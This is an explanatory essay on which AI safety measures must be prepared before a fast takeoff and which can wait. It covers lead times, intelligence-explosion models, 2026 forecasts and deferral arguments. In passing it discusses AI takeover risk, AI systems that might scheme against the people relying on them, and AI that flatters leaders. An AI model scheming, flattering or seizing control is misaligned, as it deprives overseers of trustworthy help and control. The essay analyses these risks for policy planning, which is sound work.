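# Which AI safety measures must exist before a fast takeoff, and which can wait

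## Fast takeoff, lead times and the two kinds of safety measure

Some measures for keeping advanced artificial intelligence safe must be in place before they are needed, while others can be adjusted along the way. Similarly, a stockpile of masks has to exist before an outbreak, but the rule for handing them out can change every week as doctors learn who catches the disease and how. The distinction matters most in a fast takeoff, when AI goes from roughly human-level to far more capable in months or less. The main mechanism researchers propose for this is an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing AI research dramatically accelerates AI progress. It could end in superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Laws, treaties and secure buildings commonly take years, so people would have to do without any that weren't in place before a fast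 takeoff began.

A pre-positioned measure is a safety measure that people must build, enact or agree on before a fast takeoff for it to work during one. A real-time measure is one they can design, start or adjust during the takeoff. Many measures have elements of both. A prepared option is a capacity that people build in advance and use only if later evidence calls for it. For example, two governments can work out how to inspect each other's data centres without committing to slow AI down. If they later decide to slow it down, each can check that the other is complying. Without a way to check, the decision would have little value.

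Whether a safety measure can wait depends on its lead time and its warning time. Lead time runs from the decision to create the measure until it works. Warning time runs from the first convincing evidence that the measure is needed until it is needed. If the lead time is shorter, waiting is safe and often wise, because a later design can draw on better information. If the lead time is longer, waiting amounts to deciding against the measure, even if nobody intends that. Warning time can also be zero, when the event that finally convinces people is the disaster itself. Some measures also have to be agreed early. For example, rivals may accept a limit on all of them while nobody knows who will lead, and refuse it once one of them is ahead.

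A fast takeoff shortens the warning time for every safety measure. It may also shorten some lead times, because capable AI could write software or draft an emergency plan in hours. AI would speed up pouring concrete or getting a bill through a parliament much less. The central dispute about deferral (leaving a problem to be solved later with the help of more capable AI) is how much to expect from that help.

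Writers use different labels. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), write of punting or deferring problems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that policymakers must make their preparations "in advance" and activate them as evidence comes in, which is close to the idea of a prepared option. The paper is the fullest recent account of how the acceleration would work, and its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

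### How AI research could speed itself up

A company whose model does AI research as well as a human expert could run many copies of it at once on hardware the company already has. Chan and colleagues estimate how many from tokens, the word-sized pieces in which a language model reads and writes. OpenAI alone has enough compute (the hardware and processing time used to train and run AI) to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. They allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that an expert-level model will need about as much compute to run as today's models do, which nobody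 can confirm yet.

The copies then look for software advances, such as more efficient training, better data and new algorithms. A better training method can be used in the research almost at once, whereas a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction to reach a data centre. The company uses what the copies found to build the next model. That model is a better researcher, or it runs on fewer chips, so more copies fit on the same machines. The next round therefore starts with a better or larger workforce.

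Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades without causing an intelligence explosion, because people did most of the work and a better tool sped up only a small part of it. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, though people still do much of the other work. As people's share shrinks, each advance speeds up more of the process that produces the next one.

Four frictions slow the loop. One is the limited supply of compute and data. Researchers need compute to run experiments that show which ideas work. If those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not help in that case, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training runs by the same factor. It is unclear whether experiments must grow this way.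 Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small trials, and they may get better at it. As for data, the supply of internet text is on course to become too small after 2028 to sustain even today's rate of progress, although models now learn mathematics and coding from checking their own attempts.

Tasks that are hard to automate are another friction. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and the rest has to wait for them, even infinitely fast machines can speed up the whole no more than tenfold. Models of the economy show that automation could in principle advance quickly enough to overcome this limit. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

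Some processes are also slow no matter how capable the human or AI researchers are. A frontier training run can take three months or more. Companies can partly work around this by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, but nobody has measured how much this helps.

### Diminishing returns and the five-week year

The remaining friction is diminishing returns, which economists know from many fields. As researchers use up the easy discoveries, they need ever more effort to keep progress at the same rate. Whether the growing automated workforce can offset this depends on a quantity that Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, or r.

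In their model, A stands for the quality of AI software and E for effective research labour. Quality improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ describes how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better. The returns to research effort are the ratio of the two, r = λ/β. Put less formally, if the research workforce grows steadily, software quality ends up growing r times as fast.

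Full automation changes the equation because the software is now the workforce. Doubling the software's quality also doubles the number of effective researchers, so E is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A becomes a constant times A^(λ−β). If r is below 1, each doubling of quality takes longer than the one before, and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, but r cannot stay above 1 forever because computation has physical limits.

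The calculation uses 2025 estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who looked at three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Their estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these averages, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements now take to double training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

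If a government ordered a safety measure on the day AI research became fully automatic, and the measure took a year and a half to build, the pace would have increased tenfold by the time it came into service.

The number holds only if nothing else limits progress, and it leaves out compute, data and waiting time altogether. By the ninth doubling, software quality would be doubling in about two weeks, but the training run meant to deliver part of that gain takes three months today. Unless training runs became much shorter, progress would fall behind the projected curve, and that may well happen. The estimates of r are also imprecise. Their 90% intervals extend down to about 0.7 in one subfield and 0.4 in another, so the data for those two allow for a feedback loop that dies out. In the third subfield, the whole interval is above 1, but only barely.

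The value of λ is odd too. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, yet Chan and colleagues note that researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, which should push λ below 1. If λ is set to 1 and r is unchanged, the 17 months become about 23. One possible explanation is that compute grew rapidly in the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger machines, which would bias r upward. Other errors bias r downward. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, and a count of researchers doesn't capture that one exceptional researcher can do things that many mediocre ones cannot.

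The calculation is best read as showing that an explosion is consistent with measurements so far. The seventeen-month figure is illustrative, and it counts from full automation, which no company has reached.

### The gradual view

Earlier writers imagined a more abrupt takeoff. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s of machines designing better machines until human intelligence was "left far behind". In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) recalls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fast takeoff of 2014 took minutes, hours or days, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in 2008 of weeks or less. A takeoff that fast would leave almost no room for real-time safety measures.

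The best-known alternative comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback. In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will build one that is merely decent at it, and people will already be using that one everywhere. At recent growth rates the world economy takes more than twenty years to double, so even this slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history. But it would give governments a longer warning time, with several visibly disruptive years in which to learn.

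The 2018 definition measures takeoff by changes in the economy, while an intelligence explosion happens first inside a laboratory, so different accounts of takeoff speed could both be right. A company might compress years of software progress into months while hospitals, factories and ministries change little.

Luuk gives reasons to expect such a gap. In simulations, programs search for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. A more intelligent program picks better hypotheses but can't make each test run faster. When physical tests were set to last a hundred times as long as digital ones, even a program that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 for digital tests. Compulsory authorisation also slowed the programs. In digital tasks, the highly intelligent program finished 8.6 times sooner than an ordinary one when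 neither needed permission, but only 2.8 times sooner when some steps required it.

These results follow fairly directly from the assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test, but a clever experimenter often can, by finding a quicker test or simulating the slow one. Luuk also concedes that the brakes largely don't apply to purely digital work, and AI research is almost entirely digital. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect AI research itself to be slow. It applies to the products of that research that have to pass through factories, trials and permits. Chan and colleagues similarly allow that experiments, supply chains and regulation may hold technology back even when the AI is superhuman, and that AI may become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so in general.

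The slow spread of new technology delays dangers that need new industry, but it also delays any defence that somebody has to manufacture and install. It gives no extra time to prepare for an AI system that escapes its developers' control, or for a thief who copies its model weights (the numbers that encode a trained model, so whoever has them has the model).

### The forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026 several forecasters moved their predictions for advanced AI much earlier. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI and keep the best human team in the world. Until then, the forecaster in the group who expected this milestone soonest had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines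 Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think it will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Christiano, who defined the slow takeoff in 2018, is now among those who are alarmed. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one in three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He puts the chance of an actual AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026).

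Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, takes the evidence seriously but doesn't go as far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and complains that people who ignored earlier signs are now overreacting to one report.

The report comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though any figure from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues derive a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of that outcome below 4%. They then extend several trends forward, most of which reach the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A version of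 their full model, adjusted to fit METR's figure, reaches it in February 2027. Much of the input describes a single company, so the agreement between these forecasts is weaker evidence than it appears.

The forecasts could fail, first, because that input is wrong. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the test scores, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that its index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative, according to a notice at the top of METR's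 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

OpenAI's own numbers suggest a much smaller speedup. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of a similar index, compared with 14 in an outside estimate of the trend since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, far short of double. Either the two companies differ greatly or one of the measures is inaccurate.

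Test scores may also be the wrong thing to extrapolate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the curves with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. On real research work, the tasks AI can reliably finish are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and the gap has been widening. If this holds, a superhuman AI researcher is further off than benchmark results suggest, because most of a researcher's work is messy. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds to the sceptics' case by noting that the gains of recent years came with enormous increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. In remarks reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano accepts part of this argument, describing machine learning as "messier"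 than mathematics and more short of compute, but he sees no evidence of a slowdown within four years.

The forecasts could also be too late if automation compounds faster than a straight-line projection allows. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this view. All the forecasts assume that nobody chooses to slow down, so a deliberate slowdown would make them too early, as the forecasters hope.

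The instability of these forecasts matters as much as the dates they give. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought one forecaster's date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "haven't changed much". By November they had moved their timelines by a year or more because of a single report. A government that wants to start a two-year project exactly two years before a takeoff will not get a usable date from these forecasts.

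A measure's lead time should therefore be compared with the early end of the plausible range, and weighed against the measure's downsides if the takeoff comes late or never. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, recommends a similar approach. It would let policies for workers follow labour-market effects as they appear, which makes those policies real-time measures. For the rest, it recommends contingency plans with observable triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or carrying out more than half of AI research. Such triggers are a good way to activate prepared options, but measures with long lead times need to begin earlier, because on the November forecasts the rest of the takeoff may take only months once AI does half of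 the research.

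## The argument for leaving problems to later AI, and where it fails

Someone who expects superintelligence could argue that the only problem that deserves attention now is alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. If the first superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and nobody's plans for unemployment or space law will matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to make those plans, and it will do the job better than they could have done earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this argument as a general rule, but they agree that it holds for many problems.

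MacAskill and Moorhouse give drug discovery as an example of work that can wait. If AI will soon greatly speed up the search for new drugs, a chemist who searches by hand today helps patients only in the years before that AI arrives, because its discoveries will then far exceed the chemist's. On the trends of early 2025, they expected AI research effort, measured by how many people it would take to do the same work, to grow at least 25-fold a year once it had caught up with human effort. At that rate, about 13 months after catching up, AI would have done as much research in a field as its human researchers do in ten years.

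The example works because searching for candidate drugs mostly takes thinking. Testing them on patients takes time that better thinking can't eliminate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse list drug development among the fields where slow experiments would hold AI back. A hospital network ready to run trials would probably be more useful after the AI arrived than before, since there would be more drugs to test. So some of the work should start early even in the field that best illustrates deferral.

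A more pessimistic argument for deferral is that early work would fail anyway. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, an online forum essay, considers problems that would remain after alignment, such as how to treat AI systems that may have feelings. Many resemble philosophical questions on which there has been very little progress in 300 years, and the essay's author doesn't expect meaningful progress in the next ten. The author still wants people to act early, but by pausing AI development to buy time or steering it so that later systems are more likely to solve these problems.

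The first half of the deferral argument, that misalignment makes everything else pointless, is strong only if an AI takeover is very likely. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from the group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, multiplies the benefit of other preparations by the chance of avoiding a takeover. If the chance of a takeover is 60%, those preparations keep 40% of their value, which may still be a lot. If it is 95%, they keep 5%, and nearly all effort should go into alignment or into preventing superintelligence. People therefore often disagree about deferral because they disagree about how likely a takeover is.

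The second half of the argument assumes that whoever controls an aligned superintelligence will ask it to solve the remaining problems. A commenter on the forum essay argued that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve them unasked. Another replied that "alignment" can mean either that an AI works out what is right and does it, or that it does what people want. Nearly all alignment research aims at the second, and an AI of that kind won't fix a problem its owners don't care about. The essay uses factory farming to show that people may not act on an answer even when they have one. Almost all moral philosophers agree that factory farming is wrong, but it continues.

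Some researchers would also leave alignment to later AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes handing AI systems virtually all the work of managing AI risk. This can go well only if those systems aren't scheming against the people who rely on them.

### Problems that arrive before the help

Superintelligence won't appear all at once, and the AI that comes before it can cause problems before it can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI may become able to disrupt how a society reasons, for instance through mass persuasion, before it can help govern such systems. A small group might also use AI of intermediate ability to seize a government or an AI company. Nobody could then ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. They think this danger comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because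 it is easier for an AI to help willing people who already hold some power than to take over on its own.

Sometimes the best response to an early problem is to postpone it. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose an international agreement not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System, at least for a while or without wide approval. Later AI could then help people work out how to govern such settlement before it begins. But the agreement has to be in place in advance, because without it the first country or company to launch would decide the question for everyone.

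Other opportunities disappear before the problem they address arrives. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how many drones armies build years later. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has barely changed in nearly 60 years, so a new one could easily remain in force throughout a takeoff. AI researchers can refuse to work for companies that cross agreed red lines, but that threat won't work once AI can do their jobs. Power-sharing agreements between rivals also have to come early.

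MacAskill and Moorhouse think the argument for waiting holds for most work on nanotechnology and on technology that reshapes human preferences, because they expect both technologies to arrive late in the takeoff. They would still like a few people to become experts in them now, in case either one affects something more urgent.

### Delays that intelligence cannot shorten

To show what rapid progress does to institutions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would still think and learn at their old speed. If their thinking sped up along with everything else, history would take the same course in less time. Instead, it would be as if technology had kept its historical pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and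 40 minutes a day.

Official calendars have the same problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on emergency authorisation almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Smarter scientists couldn't have shortened the notice period, though legislators could have changed it in advance.

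Leadership also changes slowly. Political terms last years, and finding a new chief executive can take months or longer, so the people in charge when a fast takeoff begins will probably still be in charge when it ends. They will have to rely on what they already know, because a minister who has never thought about AI won't have time to learn the background while making decisions.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much such delays matter. Suppose a protective device takes 24 months to develop, make and approve. AI makes research ten times as fast and manufacturing one and a half times as fast, but does not speed up approval. The last column assumes that people have already built the factory, which cuts manufacturing to two months of ordinary work, and have agreed on a one-month emergency approval procedure.

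| Stage | Months without AI | Speed-up from AI | Months with AI | Months with AI and preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 12 | 10 times | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Manufacturing | 8 | 1.5 times | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Approval | 4 | none | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | | 10.5 | 3.5 |

AI that does research ten times as fast cuts the project's length by more than half, but the project still takes about 10.5 months. Even if the research took no time, 9.3 months would remain. With six months' warning, only the version with the factory and approval procedure prepared in advance finishes in time, and all of its research was left to later AI.

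A plan that leaves everything until the warning comes would work only if the slow stages were much shorter than assumed here. They could be shorter. People might start manufacturing before approval and accept the risk of throwing the product away, or AI-controlled robots might speed up construction far more than assumed.

### Making the help come sooner and reach more people

Early work can also help AI become useful sooner. AI systems for specialised tasks often need data that somebody has to collect and well-defined questions to work on. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that gaining even a few months could matter enormously during an intelligence explosion, and might determine whether AI that can solve a problem arrives before the problem does.

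Officials also can't benefit from capable AI if they aren't allowed to use it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. Governments can revise those rules, sign confidentiality agreements with developers and train staff before a crisis. Trust may take longer to build, because politicians already choose advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology even when they could listen to impartial experts, and they may likewise follow an AI adviser when they like its advice.

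The kind of advice AI gives leaders also matters. An AI system may flatter a leader or challenge the leader's assumptions, and it may help or refuse when a politician asks how to get ahead at the public's expense. Developers describe the behaviour they want in documents called model specifications, and the standards they set now could carry over to far more capable systems. If only a few executives or officials can consult a superintelligence, everyone else will struggle to hold them to account. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favour wide access, except to dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons.

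People who favor deferral have little reason to reject this exception, because it assumes, as they do, that later AI will be able to help solve these problems. The more they expect from later AI, the more they should care about when it becomes usable, what it will do and who can use it.

### Ord and Cotton-Barratt on timing

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) examines when to work on existential risks, which are dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It begins with a reason to wait that Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone might spend ten years on a method for making AI safe, only to learn that it doesn't suit the AI people actually build, or that others would have developed it anyway. The same ten years of work would be more useful later.

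Three kinds of work are worth more when done early. One is course setting, or checking whether an effort is heading in the right direction, since a late correction wastes the work done before it. Another is self-improvement, such as education or a better-run organisation, because the benefits last for all the years that follow. The third is what Ord called growth, such as recruiting people to a cause, where an hour's work might produce a hundred hours of work later. He guessed that specific research done too early could have less than a tenth of its later value, while early work on growth or course setting could have ten times its later value.

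Ord also saw a limit to waiting, which he called serial depth. Some research has to be done in sequence, however many people join at the end, just as builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth. He was least sure of this factor, and the examples he knew from business needed a couple of years at most.

His advice assumed that there was plenty of time. In a survey from that period, the experts' median estimate for when there would be a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and the most prominent researchers' was 2050. Recruiting students made sense with 25 to 35 years left. If a takeoff is two or three years away, most students will finish their training too late. The case for waiting is also weaker, because people can already study systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones. A short horizon therefore favours direct work, along with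 any course setting that people can do quickly.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford gave another argument for early work, one that doesn't depend on early danger being likely. He started from the fact that the date AI will arrive is uncertain. If it comes late, many people will have had decades to work on its safety, but if it comes soon, only those working now can have helped. Extra work usually achieves less when a lot has already been done, so an hour spent on the early case achieves more.

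He compared the value of a little extra work on the two cases, S for AI that comes soon and L for AI that comes later. "Soon" meant within 20 years, so by about 2035, and "later" meant the 50 years after that. For a problem of unknown difficulty, he assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1 divided by the total. This gives

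v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where v is the value of the extra work, p the probability of each case, n how relevant today's work will prove to be, and r the total effort each case will receive. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates. The medians were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total effort. Multiplied together they give 3.3, so work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though colleagues thought it less than a quarter as likely.

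That model ignores growth. In a second one, all work attracts further work, so raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher permanently. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far. The median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much as the earlier one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so in this model work on the later case is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

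The estimates behind these results varied so much that the first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest figure for every term and about 150 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. He treated the result as weak evidence that people were neglecting the early case.

One of those inputs has changed a great deal since 2015. With the other medians unchanged, both models favour the early case if AI by 2035 is at least a third as likely as AI in the following 50 years. The forecasts of November 2026 are far above that threshold. The other medians have surely changed too, because AI safety has become a much larger field, but they would have to change a lot to restore the old balance.

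Ord has since revised his advice. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he puts the median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. He recommends that governments hedge against an early arrival, because the uncertainty probably won't clear up until it is too late for anything but blunt reactions. But he also thinks that people in AI safety may neglect slow projects. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he sees a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. That discount depends on the forecast, and for someone who puts the chance at 70%, the book keeps only 30% of its value.

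The right timing also depends on what a person has to offer. Forethought estimates, in a note it calls rough, that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50% better if AI research became fully automatic around 2035 than by the end of 2027, mainly because the earlier date carries more risk of extreme concentration of power. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers can plausibly achieve that larger reduction for 2027, since they can start at once. Donors probably can't, because new projects take time to absorb large sums.

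### When safety costs the most

In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) gives reasons to doubt that the need for safety work will rise steadily while AI becomes steadily better at doing it. This makes deferral harder to defend. He uses "safety tax" for the amount that developers must spend on safety in proportion to what they spend on making AI more capable. Some dangers have a lasting solution that costs little to maintain. With error-correcting codes, for example, engineers can send messages over noisy lines without solving the problem again for each new line. Other dangers, such as those in computer security, need continued work because every change in the technology gives attackers new openings.

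Many problems combine the two, so the tax rises to a peak and then settles at a lower level. How hard the tax is to meet depends mainly on how high it peaks. Companies could probably agree to spend a thousandth of their capability budget on safety. If safe development required spending a thousand times as much on safety as on capabilities, they would need extraordinary cooperation. A peak is also harder to meet if it comes suddenly or lasts a long time.

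Cotton-Barratt's *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024) places the peak for AI in the period when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as clever as people could not easily build an independent base of power. By the time strong superintelligence arrives, somebody will probably have worked out much of the theory of how to make it safe. In between, AI might speed up capabilities research much more than safety research, because capabilities are easier to measure, which makes it easier to train AI to improve them. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident of this picture.

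If Cotton-Barratt is right, the help that deferral relies on could come after the most dangerous period. That depends on which kind of research AI becomes good at first, since skill at safety research lowers the safety tax and skill at capabilities research raises it. He therefore wants early political work so that developers can coordinate on heavy safety spending when the tax peaks, as well as early work on beneficial uses of AI that might help. He also allows that researchers may be unable to meaningfully begin some safety work until AI reaches a certain level. That work has to wait, but people can prepare the money, staff and time for it in advance.

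### What a preparation is worth

None of this shows that any particular preparation is worth its price. In the simplest case, preparing pays when

cost < p × q × G

where p is the chance that people will need the measure, q the chance that it still suits the danger when it comes, and G how much better the measure would do than whatever people could improvise at the time. To take invented numbers, suppose that p is 0.2, q is 0.5 and G is 50, in the same units as the cost. The measure is then worth up to 5. It may be worth paying for even though the chance that it is both needed and suitable is only one in ten.

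The argument for deferral concerns G, the gain from preparing. If later AI could improvise something that captures 40 of those 50 units, G would fall to 10 and the measure would be worth only 1. G would be small for the research stage of the protective device but would stay large for the factory, because even a clever plan can't replace a factory that hasn't been built.

Estimates of p are uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave an 18% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, if it came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The November forecasts suggest that many people would now give a higher number. But for most measures, p is at most the chance of rapid progress, because a fast takeoff might not produce the danger the measure guards against.

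### The objection from premature preparation

Critics of early preparation can argue that q, the chance that the measure still fits, is low. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that someone in 1925 could not have foreseen most of the next century's challenges, even with great effort. Plans can also become outdated much sooner. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, neither large language models nor the transformer, the design behind them, existed. Nine years from now, the leading companies, the source of the best chips and the government in Washington may all be different. He advises less enthusiasm for plans that depend on the details of today's world.

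A badly fitting measure can also do harm, which the simple formula leaves out. Early rules attract defenders and are hard to remove. The space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years, and it would have lasted as long if it had been a bad one. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. In the numerical example, the measure is either unnecessary or unsuitable nine times out of ten. If it does 5 units of harm in each of those cases, the expected harm is 4.5, which reduces the measure's estimated value from 5 to 0.5.

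Waiting doesn't guarantee better rules, though. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says rapid progress could push decision-makers into hasty restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. An early rule based on little information should therefore be compared with a later one written in a hurry. Legislators can also limit the damage from an early rule by making it conditional. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest limits on claiming resources in space that would apply only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

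The preparations might also be wasted if the takeoff is gradual. Forethought expects institutions to respond better in that case, since they would have more warning and could probably use AI workers to help. Improvisation would improve, and G would shrink. Some preparations would be useful anyway. Sarma and colleagues recommend steady support for research programmes, training and computing infrastructure whatever one believes about timing, because all of these take years to mature. They would let policy on displaced workers follow the evidence, but they want governments to build the means of delivering help beforehand. A government can't create a system for paying millions of people in a day, even if it can decide on the payment that quickly.

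MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to the whole objection by recommending two kinds of preparation: broad measures that improve decisions in many areas, such as AI tools for forecasting and checking arguments, and specific measures that look good across many possible futures. In the formula, these measures have a high q and a low cost. A broad measure with a q of 0.9 and a gain of only 30 is worth up to 5.4, slightly more than the specialised one. They add that much of this work has little downside if the explosion never comes, and compare it to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire.

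The comparison with insurance makes the policy look better than it is. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn, and they pay in money, which is useful after any kind of fire. A safety measure helps only if it suits the danger that arrives. It is also hard to tell in advance which measures will help across many futures. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list includes a suggestion to start the intelligence explosion sooner by accelerating algorithmic progress, so that less room for improvement remains and the peak is slower. If that judgement is wrong, the explosion still starts earlier, with fewer preparations in place.

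The argument from drug discovery also applies to broad measures. Companies already have commercial reasons to build AI forecasters and fact-checkers, and next year's models may make this year's tools obsolete, so early work on them could also make little difference. A more serious weakness is that cheap, broad measures are often the quickest to put in place. A ministry can teach its staff to use AI in a few months, but a vaccine factory, or a data centre that can keep out a foreign intelligence service, is expensive, serves one purpose and needs the earliest start. A government that bought only cheap, broad measures would leave out those that are most dangerous to delay.

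Paying for an expensive measure in stages can make it worth having. Suppose the specialised measure, worth up to 5, would cost 8 to build outright. The government could spend 2 of the 8 on the design, the site and the legal permission, and the other 6 only if warning signs appeared. If the signs appear in 30% of cases, including every case of real need, the expected cost is 2 + 0.3 × 6, or 3.8, which is less than the 5 the measure could be worth. This is called a prepared option, and it works only if the builders can finish the second stage within the warning time. If the factory still needs a year of construction, six months' warning is too short and the first 2 units are wasted.

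## Defences against engineered pandemics

An engineered pandemic is an outbreak of a disease that somebody has deliberately designed or altered. Most defences against one are physical, such as masks in a warehouse or air filters in a power station, so pandemic defence is the clearest example of a safety measure with a long lead time.

AI could speed up the design of both pathogens and vaccines. But as Chan and colleagues point out, a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one person at a time. In computer security, by contrast, attack and defence might keep pace with each other because both are mostly software.

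Chan and colleagues take this point from an August 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues. According to Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), the report identifies four advantages for attackers and one for defenders. Besides the difference in speed, an attack costs far less than vaccinating billions of people. An attacker needs only one pathogen, while defenders face more than 1,500 known ones and any number of altered versions. An attacker can also keep trying after repeated failures. Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, but that advantage may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper.

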